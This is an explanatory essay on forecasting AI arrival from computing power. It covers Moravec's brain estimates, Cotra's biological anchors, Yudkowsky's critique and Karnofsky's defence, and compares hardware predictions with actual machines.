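# Whether forecasts of AI from computing power were vindicated or lucky

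## How a forecast from computing power is built

A compute-anchored forecast is a prediction of the year when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much computation that ability requires, usually from facts about the brain, then extrapolates hardware growth to find the year when machines will supply that much. People have made such forecasts since the 1980s, most often for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. The best-known early forecast was nearly right about hardware but wrong about the date of human-level AI. Since then, AI has improved very fast while developers put far more computation into it. Some people think this history vindicates the method, while others think the forecasters who now look good were lucky.

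Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made that early forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the same kind of argument to many more readers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote the most elaborate version, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually known as Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, the foundation's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained and defended the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex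 Ten, reviewed the dispute in 2022 and returned to it in 2026.

### Four inputs

In this field, compute means the amount of calculation that hardware does, or its capacity to do it. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. They measure a machine's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). The totals are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

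A forecast first needs an estimate of how much compute someone will be able to buy, and at what price. The price can matter as much as the quantity. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) judged that the largest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of a human brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. He still predicted humanlike machines only in the 2020s, when he expected the same power to cost about $1,000, because he reasoned that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Someone who used the same brain estimate and trend line but assumed a buyer willing to spend more could have defended a date more than a decade earlier.

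The forecaster must also say how much compute the AI requires. That amount is always relative to the methods known at some date, because people who understand more about building minds can build one with less hardware. Yudkowsky treats the timing of human-level AI as the result of three factors: the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the compute required at each level of knowledge. Computing power rises steadily on a graph, but knowledge is much harder to quantify, and he writes that "we know almost nothing" about the function.

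Forecasters count growing knowledge as algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods cut that compute to a third in a year, forecasters treat the gain as equal to tripling the hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year.

The remaining step is to estimate the delay between having enough hardware and having the system. A post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, contrasts two possibilities. AI might arrive slowly, at the pace that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) allows. Or somebody might find the missing idea late, when the computing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful, and progress would then be rapid. Moravec (1998) favoured the gradual picture,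 describing the arrival of intelligent machines in *Power and Presence* as "paced by the growth of computing power." Cotra's main forecasts set the delay close to zero, and Karnofsky lists this among the ways her dates could be too early. Besides having enough hardware, developers have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, which may prove prohibitively difficult.

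### The waiting-time formula

With the delay set aside, the rest is a division:

years to wait = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The forecast divides the gap between the compute required and the compute available now by the rate at which that gap closes. The gap is the difference between the log₁₀ values of the two amounts. The rate is the sum of the gains from cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, each measured in orders of magnitude. These gains are added because the underlying factors multiply, so a tenfold gain from budgets and a tenfold gain from algorithms make two orders of magnitude.

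Suppose that effective compute doubles every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand every ten years. If the AI requires a billion times more compute than anyone can now afford, the wait is about thirty years. If that estimate of the requirement is too low by a factor of a thousand, the wait is about forty years. A thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years, which is why the method looks robust. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec defend himself on these grounds, saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only "7 years or so."

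An error in the growth rate, by contrast, affects the entire wait rather than part of it. Such an error is easy to make because the rate has varied. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. If capacity must grow by nine orders of magnitude, or about thirty doublings, the wait is sixty years at the post-war rate, forty-five at the 1980s rate and thirty at the late-1990s rate, all with the same estimate for the brain. The same error in the rate shifts the forecast by more years when the event is further off.

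Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares this with an estimate of 10.7-fold from later data. It describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude between the compute available and the compute required. Closing that gap would take about twenty-two years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and less than twelve at 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, Cotra would have had to misjudge the compute requirement by a factor of several hundred thousand for that error alone to shift the date by the same ten years.

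### Running a mind and training one

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

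Two decades later Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of making the estimate, including Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gave more weight to counting what the brain's own mechanisms do, and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Moravec's figure falls well within the plausible range, though he counted instructions, which are not quite the same unit as floating-point operations.

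These are all estimates of running compute, the number of operations per second needed to run a finished system. By that measure, powerful enough hardware already existed when Carlsmith wrote. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Yet nobody could make it think. Part of the explanation, and the part a forecaster can quantify, is training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a system. Modern AI developers show a neural network an enormous number of examples and adjust it slightly after each, instead of writing out the rules it follows. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier called ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

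Moravec knew that training a mind could take more computing power than running one. In his 1998 paper he expected factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything a robot could carry, to do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. But he based his date on the price of the robot's own computer. Cotra instead estimated the computation needed for training. One of her lower estimates for a transformative model is 10³¹ FLOP. The supercomputer Fugaku, which is fast enough to run a mind on Carlsmith's figures, would need about 800,000 years to perform that many operations.

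The switch to training requirements also changes what the forecast leaves out. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A training requirement therefore includes some of the difficulty of inventing the software, which the older forecasts had left to the unexplained delay. How much it includes depends on whether known training methods can produce the ability at all.

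### Biological anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute AI requires, based on some quantity in nature. Moravec used one, the compute the brain uses to run. Cotra used six, and for each she gave a probability distribution for the compute needed to train AI with 2020 methods. The table lists her medians.

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
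| Human lifetime | Operations in one brain from birth to about age 32: 10²⁴ | 10²⁷, raised to 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Running compute of the brain | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Information in human DNA, 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, together with the brain's running compute | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Running compute of the brain | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Running compute of the brain | 10³⁸ |
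| Evolution | Operations in all nervous systems since the first neurons: 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |

She gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her estimate for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because human designs may be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. From the proportions of existing networks, she calculated that a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She then used experience with smaller models to estimate how many examples a model that size would need. Training compute is the number of operations per second of activity, times the seconds in each example, times the number of examples.

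The number of seconds per example is called the horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. This feedback is immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take years when it is learning to found companies. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three cases, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Each step up multiplies the computation required by a thousand or more.

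The other anchors are rougher. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a rate that assumes the typical ancestor was like a nematode worm and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment. The genome anchor treats the bytes of human DNA as a model's parameters. Cotra doubted this anchor, partly because it makes some abilities look too cheap to train. She supposed that a model might need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as well as a person does. If genome size determined the cost, training a model of that size to do this would have cost around $2 million in 2020, but nobody had trained a model that could.

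Cotra's raw figure for the human lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, is only ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. She raised it by a factor of a thousand because AI learns from far more data than a person does; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then removed the low end of the distribution, since companies could already afford training runs of that size and would surely have built transformative AI if that were enough. This last correction is sensible, but it relies on the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived, not on biology, so a forecaster who makes it in any year will never conclude that transformative AI is overdue.

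The median estimates span fourteen orders of magnitude from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, or about forty-seven years at one doubling a year. The forecast in the worked example is therefore robust to a thousandfold error, but much less robust to the choice of anchor. Cotra handled this spread by taking a weighted average of the anchors. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, leaving an average near a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, which he thinks is the most plausible anchor anyway. He cannot tell whether the averaging worked as intended or was "just good luck."

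### What there is to vindicate

Forecasts from computing power make a claim about hardware, a claim about the date of human-level AI, and a claim that compute drives progress in AI. A forecaster can be right about any of them and wrong about the others, and luck would mean something different in each case.

The hardware claim, which anyone can check, is that a machine of a stated power will exist at a stated price by a stated year. A forecaster would be lucky if his errors cancelled out, for example because chips improved more slowly than expected while buyers spent more, or if the trend lasted for reasons he had no grounds to expect. Moravec did give grounds for expecting the trend to last. He recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had published detailed reasons why chips were near their limits, and he described how the industry got round those limits. He argued that the similar warnings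 of 1996 underrated the technology already in laboratories.

A forecast date can be right by luck if errors in the formula's inputs cancel. A forecaster who sees a gap of nine orders of magnitude between available compute and what a mind requires, and assumes one doubling a year, predicts AI in thirty years. If the true gap is eighteen orders and effective compute doubles every six months, AI still arrives in thirty years, even though the forecaster underestimated what a mind requires by a factor of a billion. A date can also be right because somebody builds AI by a route unrelated to the calculation. Yudkowsky allows for this in his dialogue, where his own character concedes in 1988 that strong AI might well appear around 2010, even though the argument for that year is broken.

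Judging a forecast also depends on whether the forecaster meant to name a year. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, used the report to support looser statements: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. If transformative AI arrived in 2033, a reader who had taken Cotra's median of 2052 as the prediction would see a large miss, but Karnofsky's statements would still hold. They are also compatible with many other outcomes, so any one outcome does less to confirm them.

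The causal claim, that AI improves mainly because compute grows, is the hardest to check. Moravec supported it with examples. Programs could track a white line on computers that ran a million instructions per second, and could follow a road on computers that ran a hundred million. Software for reading printed text relied on hand-made rules when computers were slow and learned from examples once they were fast. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if the computer on the median researcher's desk sets the pace, Moravec would endorse giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Or, Hanson asked, did he mean the largest machine available to any researcher? The two interpretations lead to different predictions, but a list of successes ordered by computer speed is consistent with both.

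A forecast from computing power would be lucky about the cause if it had simply picked one of several rising quantities. The number of researchers, their funding and their accumulated knowledge also grew over the same decades. Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy, believes that compute contributed the most. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reproduces a comment in which he concedes that if compute and labour had risen in perfect step, their history could not show which contributed more. He looks to evidence that separates them, such as experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware.

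## The argument that brain comparisons cannot date AI, and the reply

Experiments of the kind Shulman wants could show how much computing power contributed to past progress. Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, that even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast computing power would grow could not use the brain to work out when AI will arrive. He made this case in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue that runs from 1988 to 2020. A character called Eliezer argues with Moravec, then with an unnamed person on the internet who has added up the computation done by evolution, and finally with Open Philanthropy. Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had treated the real Moravec unfairly.

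Most of his objections count against a forecast that names the year transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky replied later that month that Cotra's report is better read as setting a date by which transformative AI will probably have arrived, and fewer of the objections count against that kind of claim.

### Two lines that have to cross

Yudkowsky imagines a graph with one line for the hardware available to AI developers, which rises over time, and another for the hardware they need, which falls as their knowledge grows. AI arrives sometime after the lines meet, so he is confident that it will arrive eventually. To predict when, a forecaster has to know where the falling line is now and how steeply it falls, and he thinks nobody knows either.

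Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law, which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. A careful analyst might combine several estimates of that minimum, each with wide margins, but if none of the methods had any connection to the truth, the combined estimate wouldn't either. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec did something similar. In his view, Moravec studied the hardware trend and the retina with care, but the brain's computing power is a fact about what evolution built, and nobody can work out from it how much computing power people would need to build AI in a given year.

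This defeats the forecast if the forecaster knows nothing at all about the requirement, but someone who knows only a wide range can still say something about the coming decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twenty orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cover that range in about thirty-six years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, and in about nineteen at the faster rate that Astral Codex Ten later compared with hers.

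ESRogs, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that researchers can estimate the missing number, which is how efficiently AI uses computation compared with a brain. They can look at how much compute past systems used to match people at various tasks, and how that amount varies between tasks and over time. ESRogs doubts that the remaining uncertainty would be large enough to make the biological anchors useless.

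But a forecaster who gives a range of twenty orders of magnitude needs a reason for its upper limit. Yudkowsky's history of machine learning suggests that for some abilities, at some dates, there is no upper limit. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the answers of 107 separate models. A researcher today would wonder why the team didn't train one large model. According to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to get better results by using much more computation. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones did not work. If he is right, many later achievements would have required effectively infinite hardware with the methods of 2007, and the requirement became finite only when the methods changed.

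In the comments, Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, suggested how the trend could still hold. In his account, more compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which returns fall steeply, and new algorithms matter mainly because they extend that range. Progress across successive algorithms could then follow compute fairly smoothly, even though no single algorithm could have sustained it. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who also works on alignment, found it suspicious that one smooth relation should persist across very different algorithms. Xu's account requires somebody to find each new algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists. That may well have been true of recent AI, but nothing about the brain implies it.

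### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that if we could generally expect AI once machines match the brain's use of a resource, then matching its energy use should be as good a guide to AI's arrival as matching its computation. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject the energy comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to drive currents through transistors. Yudkowsky thinks people accept the computation comparison only because they don't know how brains use computation or how future AI will use it. He expects that if they learned the details, they would find those uses just as different.

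Karnofsky replied that a forecast based on power consumption would interest him if there were a sensible measure of power that left out waste, and if AI improved systematically as it used more. In this hypothetical case, machines would also be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use just as they began to succeed at vision and speech, and they would have started to show insect-like abilities at around the power an insect uses. He evidently believes that computation fits this description. He also thinks there is more reason to expect programmers to roughly match the brain's efficiency with computation than to expect engineers to match its efficiency with power.

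This reply succeeds against the idea that one resource is as good as another. Extra electrical power improves an AI only by allowing more computation, whereas extra computation has improved AI directly. But most of Karnofsky's conditions concern whether AI improves as the resource grows, not whether it matches a human when it uses as much of the resource as a human does. The comparison with insects is relevant to that second question, because it gives another point at which machine and animal might match. Yudkowsky uses a similar test against Moravec and gets the opposite result. He says that if equal computation led to equal ability, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

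Both men could be right about their own decades. Hardware able to support a spider's abilities may have existed for many years before anyone knew how to program it. Such a delay would make a forecast of 2010 wrong, but it matters much less to a claim that AI will probably exist by the end of the century.

### Correcting the last forecaster

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Yudkowsky's unnamed forecaster of 2006 decides that Moravec left out the computation needed to create intelligence, and counts the operations performed by all the brains that evolved before ours. He gets about 10⁴³, though Yudkowsky admits he forgot the exact figure; Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10⁴¹. Open Philanthropy then replaces the computation needed to evolve a brain with the computation needed to train a neural network of similar size. In Yudkowsky's view, each forecaster notices that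 the last one picked the wrong biological quantity, picks another, and trusts the result.

He treats the earlier failures only as grounds for doubt about the latest attempt, not as proof that it is wrong, because a line of reasoning sometimes has one fault and works once someone fixes it. Cotra also drew on more than biology. She took the size of her model from the brain, but she based the number of training examples on experience with neural networks, so that part of her calculation describes how developers build AI.

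Yudkowsky answers that Cotra's report describes how people built AI in 2020. When Moravec was writing, a programmer gave a chess program a method of searching through possible moves, ran it, and it played chess. The program might need some adjustment, but nobody expected to spend millions of times more computation on preparing it than on using it. In 1999 Yudkowsky himself expected AI to learn a great deal, but to do so while thinking, with no separate training phase. So Moravec could have corrected every mistake that was visible in 1988 and still left out training, which later became the largest use of computation. The first human-level AI might likewise contain some major part that is not a neural network, in which case Cotra's numbers of parameters and training examples might not apply to it.

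Karnofsky accepts that new approaches may come, but he would not bet on a new paradigm by 2040. He points out that when he wrote, deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that neural networks of some kind had been a serious contender throughout the field's history. He suggests that if researchers changed direction more often before 2012, it was probably because they were making less progress.

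Overlooking a requirement such as training compute can invalidate bounds as well as exact dates. Yudkowsky's dialogue contains an example, although he does not use it this way. Humbali, a character who keeps urging Eliezer to be less confident, proposes treating Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second as the middle of a wide range. He says AI would probably have arrived by the time the best supercomputers reached 10¹⁹, which allows for a millionfold error. According to a footnote, 10¹⁹ is equivalent to ten TPU v4 pods, computing clusters that Google was using in 2021. Hardware had therefore roughly reached the top of Humbali's range, but nobody had built human-level AI. The bound failed despite its wide margin because it counted only the compute needed to run an AI, and the compute it left out exceeded that margin.

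### Knowledge only grows

The next argument seems to let forecasters predict the direction of their error. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, so the computing power they need to build AI can only fall. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the evolution estimate in 2006 as absurdly large, without foreseeing that gradient descent, now the standard way of adjusting a neural network during training, would take over. Copying evolution appealed to people because it required no idea of how to design a mind. Forecasters could predict that somebody would find a method that needed less computing power, even though nobody could predict which one.

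Yudkowsky expects the same to happen to Cotra's estimate. On her figures, developers would update a model with 300 trillion parameters about ten trillion times. He is sure that if AI arrives in 2040, they will have built it another way, because researchers have every incentive to look for a cheaper and faster method.

He also argues that a mind could in principle need less computation than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate many slow processors by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some tasks consist of steps that must follow one another. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. Jacob Cannell, who often writes about brains and hardware, said in the comments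 that practical computers are running up against physical limits and that the brain is at best already at the same limits. The point about serial speed is more relevant than the one about energy, because the forecast depends on the number of operations a mind needs, and a brain could waste energy on each operation without performing unnecessary ones.

Open Philanthropy's character objects that Cotra's model already assumes better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that at that pace, methods became only about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods with fifty times the compute should reproduce any achievement of 2021. For example, someone using 2006 technology should be able to play Go at a professional level with only eight to sixteen times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players,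 but he clearly thinks this is impossible.

If he is right about Go, Cotra's method has a more basic problem than its halving rate. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then lowered that estimate year by year. This assumes that those methods would succeed with some finite amount of computing power. If no finite amount would have been enough for Go with 2006 methods, a forecaster using the same procedure that year would have had to invent a starting figure, and the resulting date could have been too early or too late.

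Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, thought Cotra's model could accommodate most of this argument. He agreed that halving the computing requirement every two and a half years is too slow, because that rate reflects ordinary incremental progress and leaves out the important ideas that arrive about once a decade, but he saw this as a reason to change one number in the model. Yudkowsky had also suggested that anyone who insists on biology should at least imagine a scale from the computation used by evolution down to the computation needed to run one brain, and notice that gradient descent had already moved the requirement ten orders of magnitude along it. Kokotajlo replied that Bio Anchors already does this, since nearly all of its probability lies between the evolution anchor and the lifetime anchor and shifts towards lower requirements over time.

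### Uninformative or too late

By this stage Yudkowsky has called the estimate both worthless and predictably too high, and his Open Philanthropy character asks him to choose. If the method Cotra describes would work with about as much computing power as she states, then discovering more efficient methods can only bring AI sooner, so her estimate is too high but useful as an upper limit. If the method might not work, or might need far more computing power, her estimate is not an upper limit, but then nobody can say that it is too high.

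Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and now says that the biological estimate gives us very little information about when AI will arrive. He separately thinks Open Philanthropy's dates are too late, based on his own view of AI. These positions are consistent, but the revision weakens the argument considerably. Growing knowledge will lower the computing requirement from wherever it stands today, but whether Cotra's figure is too high also depends on where the requirement stood when she wrote and whether she allowed for too little progress.

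In 1988 the same argument would have suggested that engineers would find a design that needed less computation than the brain, and so that AI would come before Moravec's date of 2010. The Open Philanthropy character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes this criticism too, and Yudkowsky says he gives it some weight. As a young man he had talked of beating Moravec's date and aiming for 2005, and he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. His defence is that he also tells Moravec the estimate is useless for timing. A mind may be able to run on less computation than a brain uses, and the first people to build one may still need far more.

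### A latest date instead of a year

Karnofsky's defence takes the argument about knowledge and turns it to Cotra's advantage. Suppose there are several possible routes to transformative AI, each of which becomes affordable at some date. If developers take whichever becomes available first, then

date of arrival = earliest of the dates for all routes ≤ date for any one route

A forecaster who can estimate when one route to transformative AI will work therefore has a latest date for its arrival, even if developers end up using another route. Cotra argued in a section of her report that by the time her route, training a very large model, is affordable, somebody will plausibly have developed transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky quotes this section to show that she never assumed deep learning would be the final method, although Yudkowsky's dialogue implies that she did.

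On this interpretation, the anchors can be useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble a brain. Karnofsky defends even the evolution estimate as a relevant ceiling, because he believes people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Cotra's model gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century even on that anchor.

It does not entirely describe what Cotra did, however. She listed reasons why her probabilities might be too low, above all the chance of an entirely different route to AI, and she expected this to matter most for distant years such as 2075. She also thought they might be too high in the near term, because a shortage of suitable data, reliability testing or regulation could delay a project that already had enough compute. After weighing these reasons, she recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky was therefore attacking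 a claim that the report did make. He also pointed out that its median was thirty years away, which is where forecasters always put AI, according to Platt's law.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds. Near the end of the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper limit on the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that it does only if the architecture "can, in fact, work at all to produce human intelligence", which he thinks is probably false. He suspected that a version of GPT-3 enlarged to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models provided a test of this prediction.

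This objection applies even to a forecast that only sets a bound. In the formula, a route that never works has no date, so it puts no limit on when AI arrives by other routes. Karnofsky responded that he did not expect the exact GPT design to succeed either, but he thought something close to it would be a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve the methods and training environments. Both men considered the assumption tentative, but Yudkowsky thought it was probably false and Karnofsky thought it was probably true. Their disagreement is about deep learning, and estimates of the brain do little to settle it.

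One of Karnofsky's readers argued that the bound could also fail if developers had affordable compute but lacked the right data. Language models could learn by predicting the next word in the vast amount of text people had already written, but there may be no equally convenient supply of data for the other abilities that transformative AI needs. Karnofsky agreed that this was one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still expected developers to solve the problem. They would put their effort into data once compute was plentiful, they would have decades to do it, and AI systems might learn a great deal by competing with one another.

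A defender of the bound could rely instead on the evolution anchor, since evolution certainly produced intelligence. But its 10⁴³ operations are a trillion times Cotra's estimate for a neural network with a short horizon, and another reader asked what use so distant a limit could be. Someone replied that it still narrows the range. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between present compute and the limit, each order has a 5% chance when the limit is twenty orders away and a 2.5% chance when it is forty away. The reader was not persuaded, because the compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force does not show whether neural networks will stop improving first. In this example the limit at most doubles the probability for the next few orders of magnitude, and only for somebody with no better reason to favour one part of the range.

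### What to use instead

Yudkowsky recommends throwing the whole model away, so that it cannot influence anyone's thinking, and expecting no good information about timing until AI is very close. He says people without special knowledge should adopt plans that work with two years' warning or less. He refuses to name his own median year, though he admits that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

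Kokotajlo objected that people need probabilities for particular years to make ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school or which research project to begin. He considered Cotra's framework the best available way to get them, though he used his own estimate of the compute required and treated the six anchors as only one source of evidence. Adam Shimi, who had written an analysis of Yudkowsky's reasoning, answered that setting the anchors aside does not help, because Kokotajlo still had to say how much compute AI needs, which Yudkowsky believes nobody can know in advance.

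David Dalrymple, a researcher who comments as davidad, took a position between them in the same discussion. He did not think Yudkowsky was wrong to ignore the anchors and rely on an intuitive model of how AI comes about. He based his own forecast somewhat on the anchors, but more on benchmark trends and on how impressive AI systems seemed to him. He thought that someone without an intuitive model would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's probabilities. He also thought the report could be useful to people who assume that AI cannot arrive until machines pass some biological threshold and that the threshold is a century away. Calculating when machines will pass it could persuade those people to expect AI sooner.

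The dialogue contains an argument against treating Open Philanthropy's forecast as the natural starting point. Humbali claims that anyone unsure of their own view should move their forecast towards 2050, because a wider spread of dates expresses less confidence. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It is far more spread out, but it implies about a 99% chance that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to agree would be overconfident. Uncertainty by itself therefore does not favour a median thirty years away over one ten years away, so anyone who starts from Cotra's probabilities needs to believe her reasoning has some merit.

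The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky could not claim a forecasting method had never worked without comparing its record with that of an alternative. His impression was that forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought this standard was too demanding. He had talked to several very good forecasters whose methods were complicated and hard to explain, and he had still learned from them when they said that some other method did not work. Christiano accepted that a critic need not describe a complete replacement. But he maintained that Yudkowsky's phrase "the trick that never works" was an overstatement, made without evidence about whether the method had worked. He also thought Moravec's 1988 views looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's views from ten years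 later.

Christiano is right about the title. Yudkowsky's arguments give good reasons to distrust a year calculated from the brain alone, but a poorly justified method can still produce better dates than intuition. Finding out whether this one has requires comparing its forecasts with what happened.

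## What the hardware forecasters predicted and what happened

Moravec, the forecaster people argue about most, traced in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how his expectations had changed over thirty years. In 1974 he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that a machine would need about 10¹² operations per second. Intel had begun to sell single-chip computers, and he thought an Apollo-scale project could connect a million of them within about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he accepted that no such project would happen, and thought instead that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years.

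Moravec also gave a date for AI in those years, and it was wrong. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) argued that the computers in AI laboratories were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human sight, hearing and common sense. He believed engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade." He could say in his defence that nobody spent the money, but a forecast of AI has to include what people will pay for, and he seems to have learned that. By the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer for AI was unlikely, so in *Mind Children* he calculated when the computing power would be cheap enough for ordinary buyers.

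Others made similar forecasts over the next two decades. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and expected superhuman AI in the first third of this century. In 1999 the young Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his date. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, and human-level AI to exist by 2029. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has long given a date of about 2028.

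### The hardware

In 1988, Moravec expected that if computers continued to improve at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. A fall from $10 million to $1,000 is about thirteen halvings in twenty years, so he was assuming that the price of a given amount of computing would halve every eighteen months.

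Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer forecast, and gives 2008 as the actual year. But an earlier machine also qualifies. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over ten trillion operations per second. The forecast was therefore met on both power and price more than five years early.

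The personal computer also came early, if graphics cards count. In 2017 Nvidia began selling the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 card that can perform about eleven trillion floating-point operations per second. Few programs reach that speed, and the buyer still needs a computer to put the card in, but it went on sale thirteen years before Moravec's forecast date of 2030.

By then he had raised his estimate for the brain from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He had decided in the late 1990s that he should have scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by the number of neurons, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. New data also showed that the cost of computing had been falling faster than before, so he could keep the price at $1,000 and the year at about 2030. The two corrections roughly offset each other, so comparing only the deadlines would hide the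 tenfold change in his estimate for the brain.

The new forecast also looks good. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers of the next decade would be more than powerful enough to match a brain. Vinge (2010) observed in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, that the largest machines had reached petaflops, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, and judged that hardware was still in line with Moravec's forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, which is about half of Moravec's target for a $1,000 computer after adjusting for price. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs commonly use, the card roughly meets the target, several years before the deadline.

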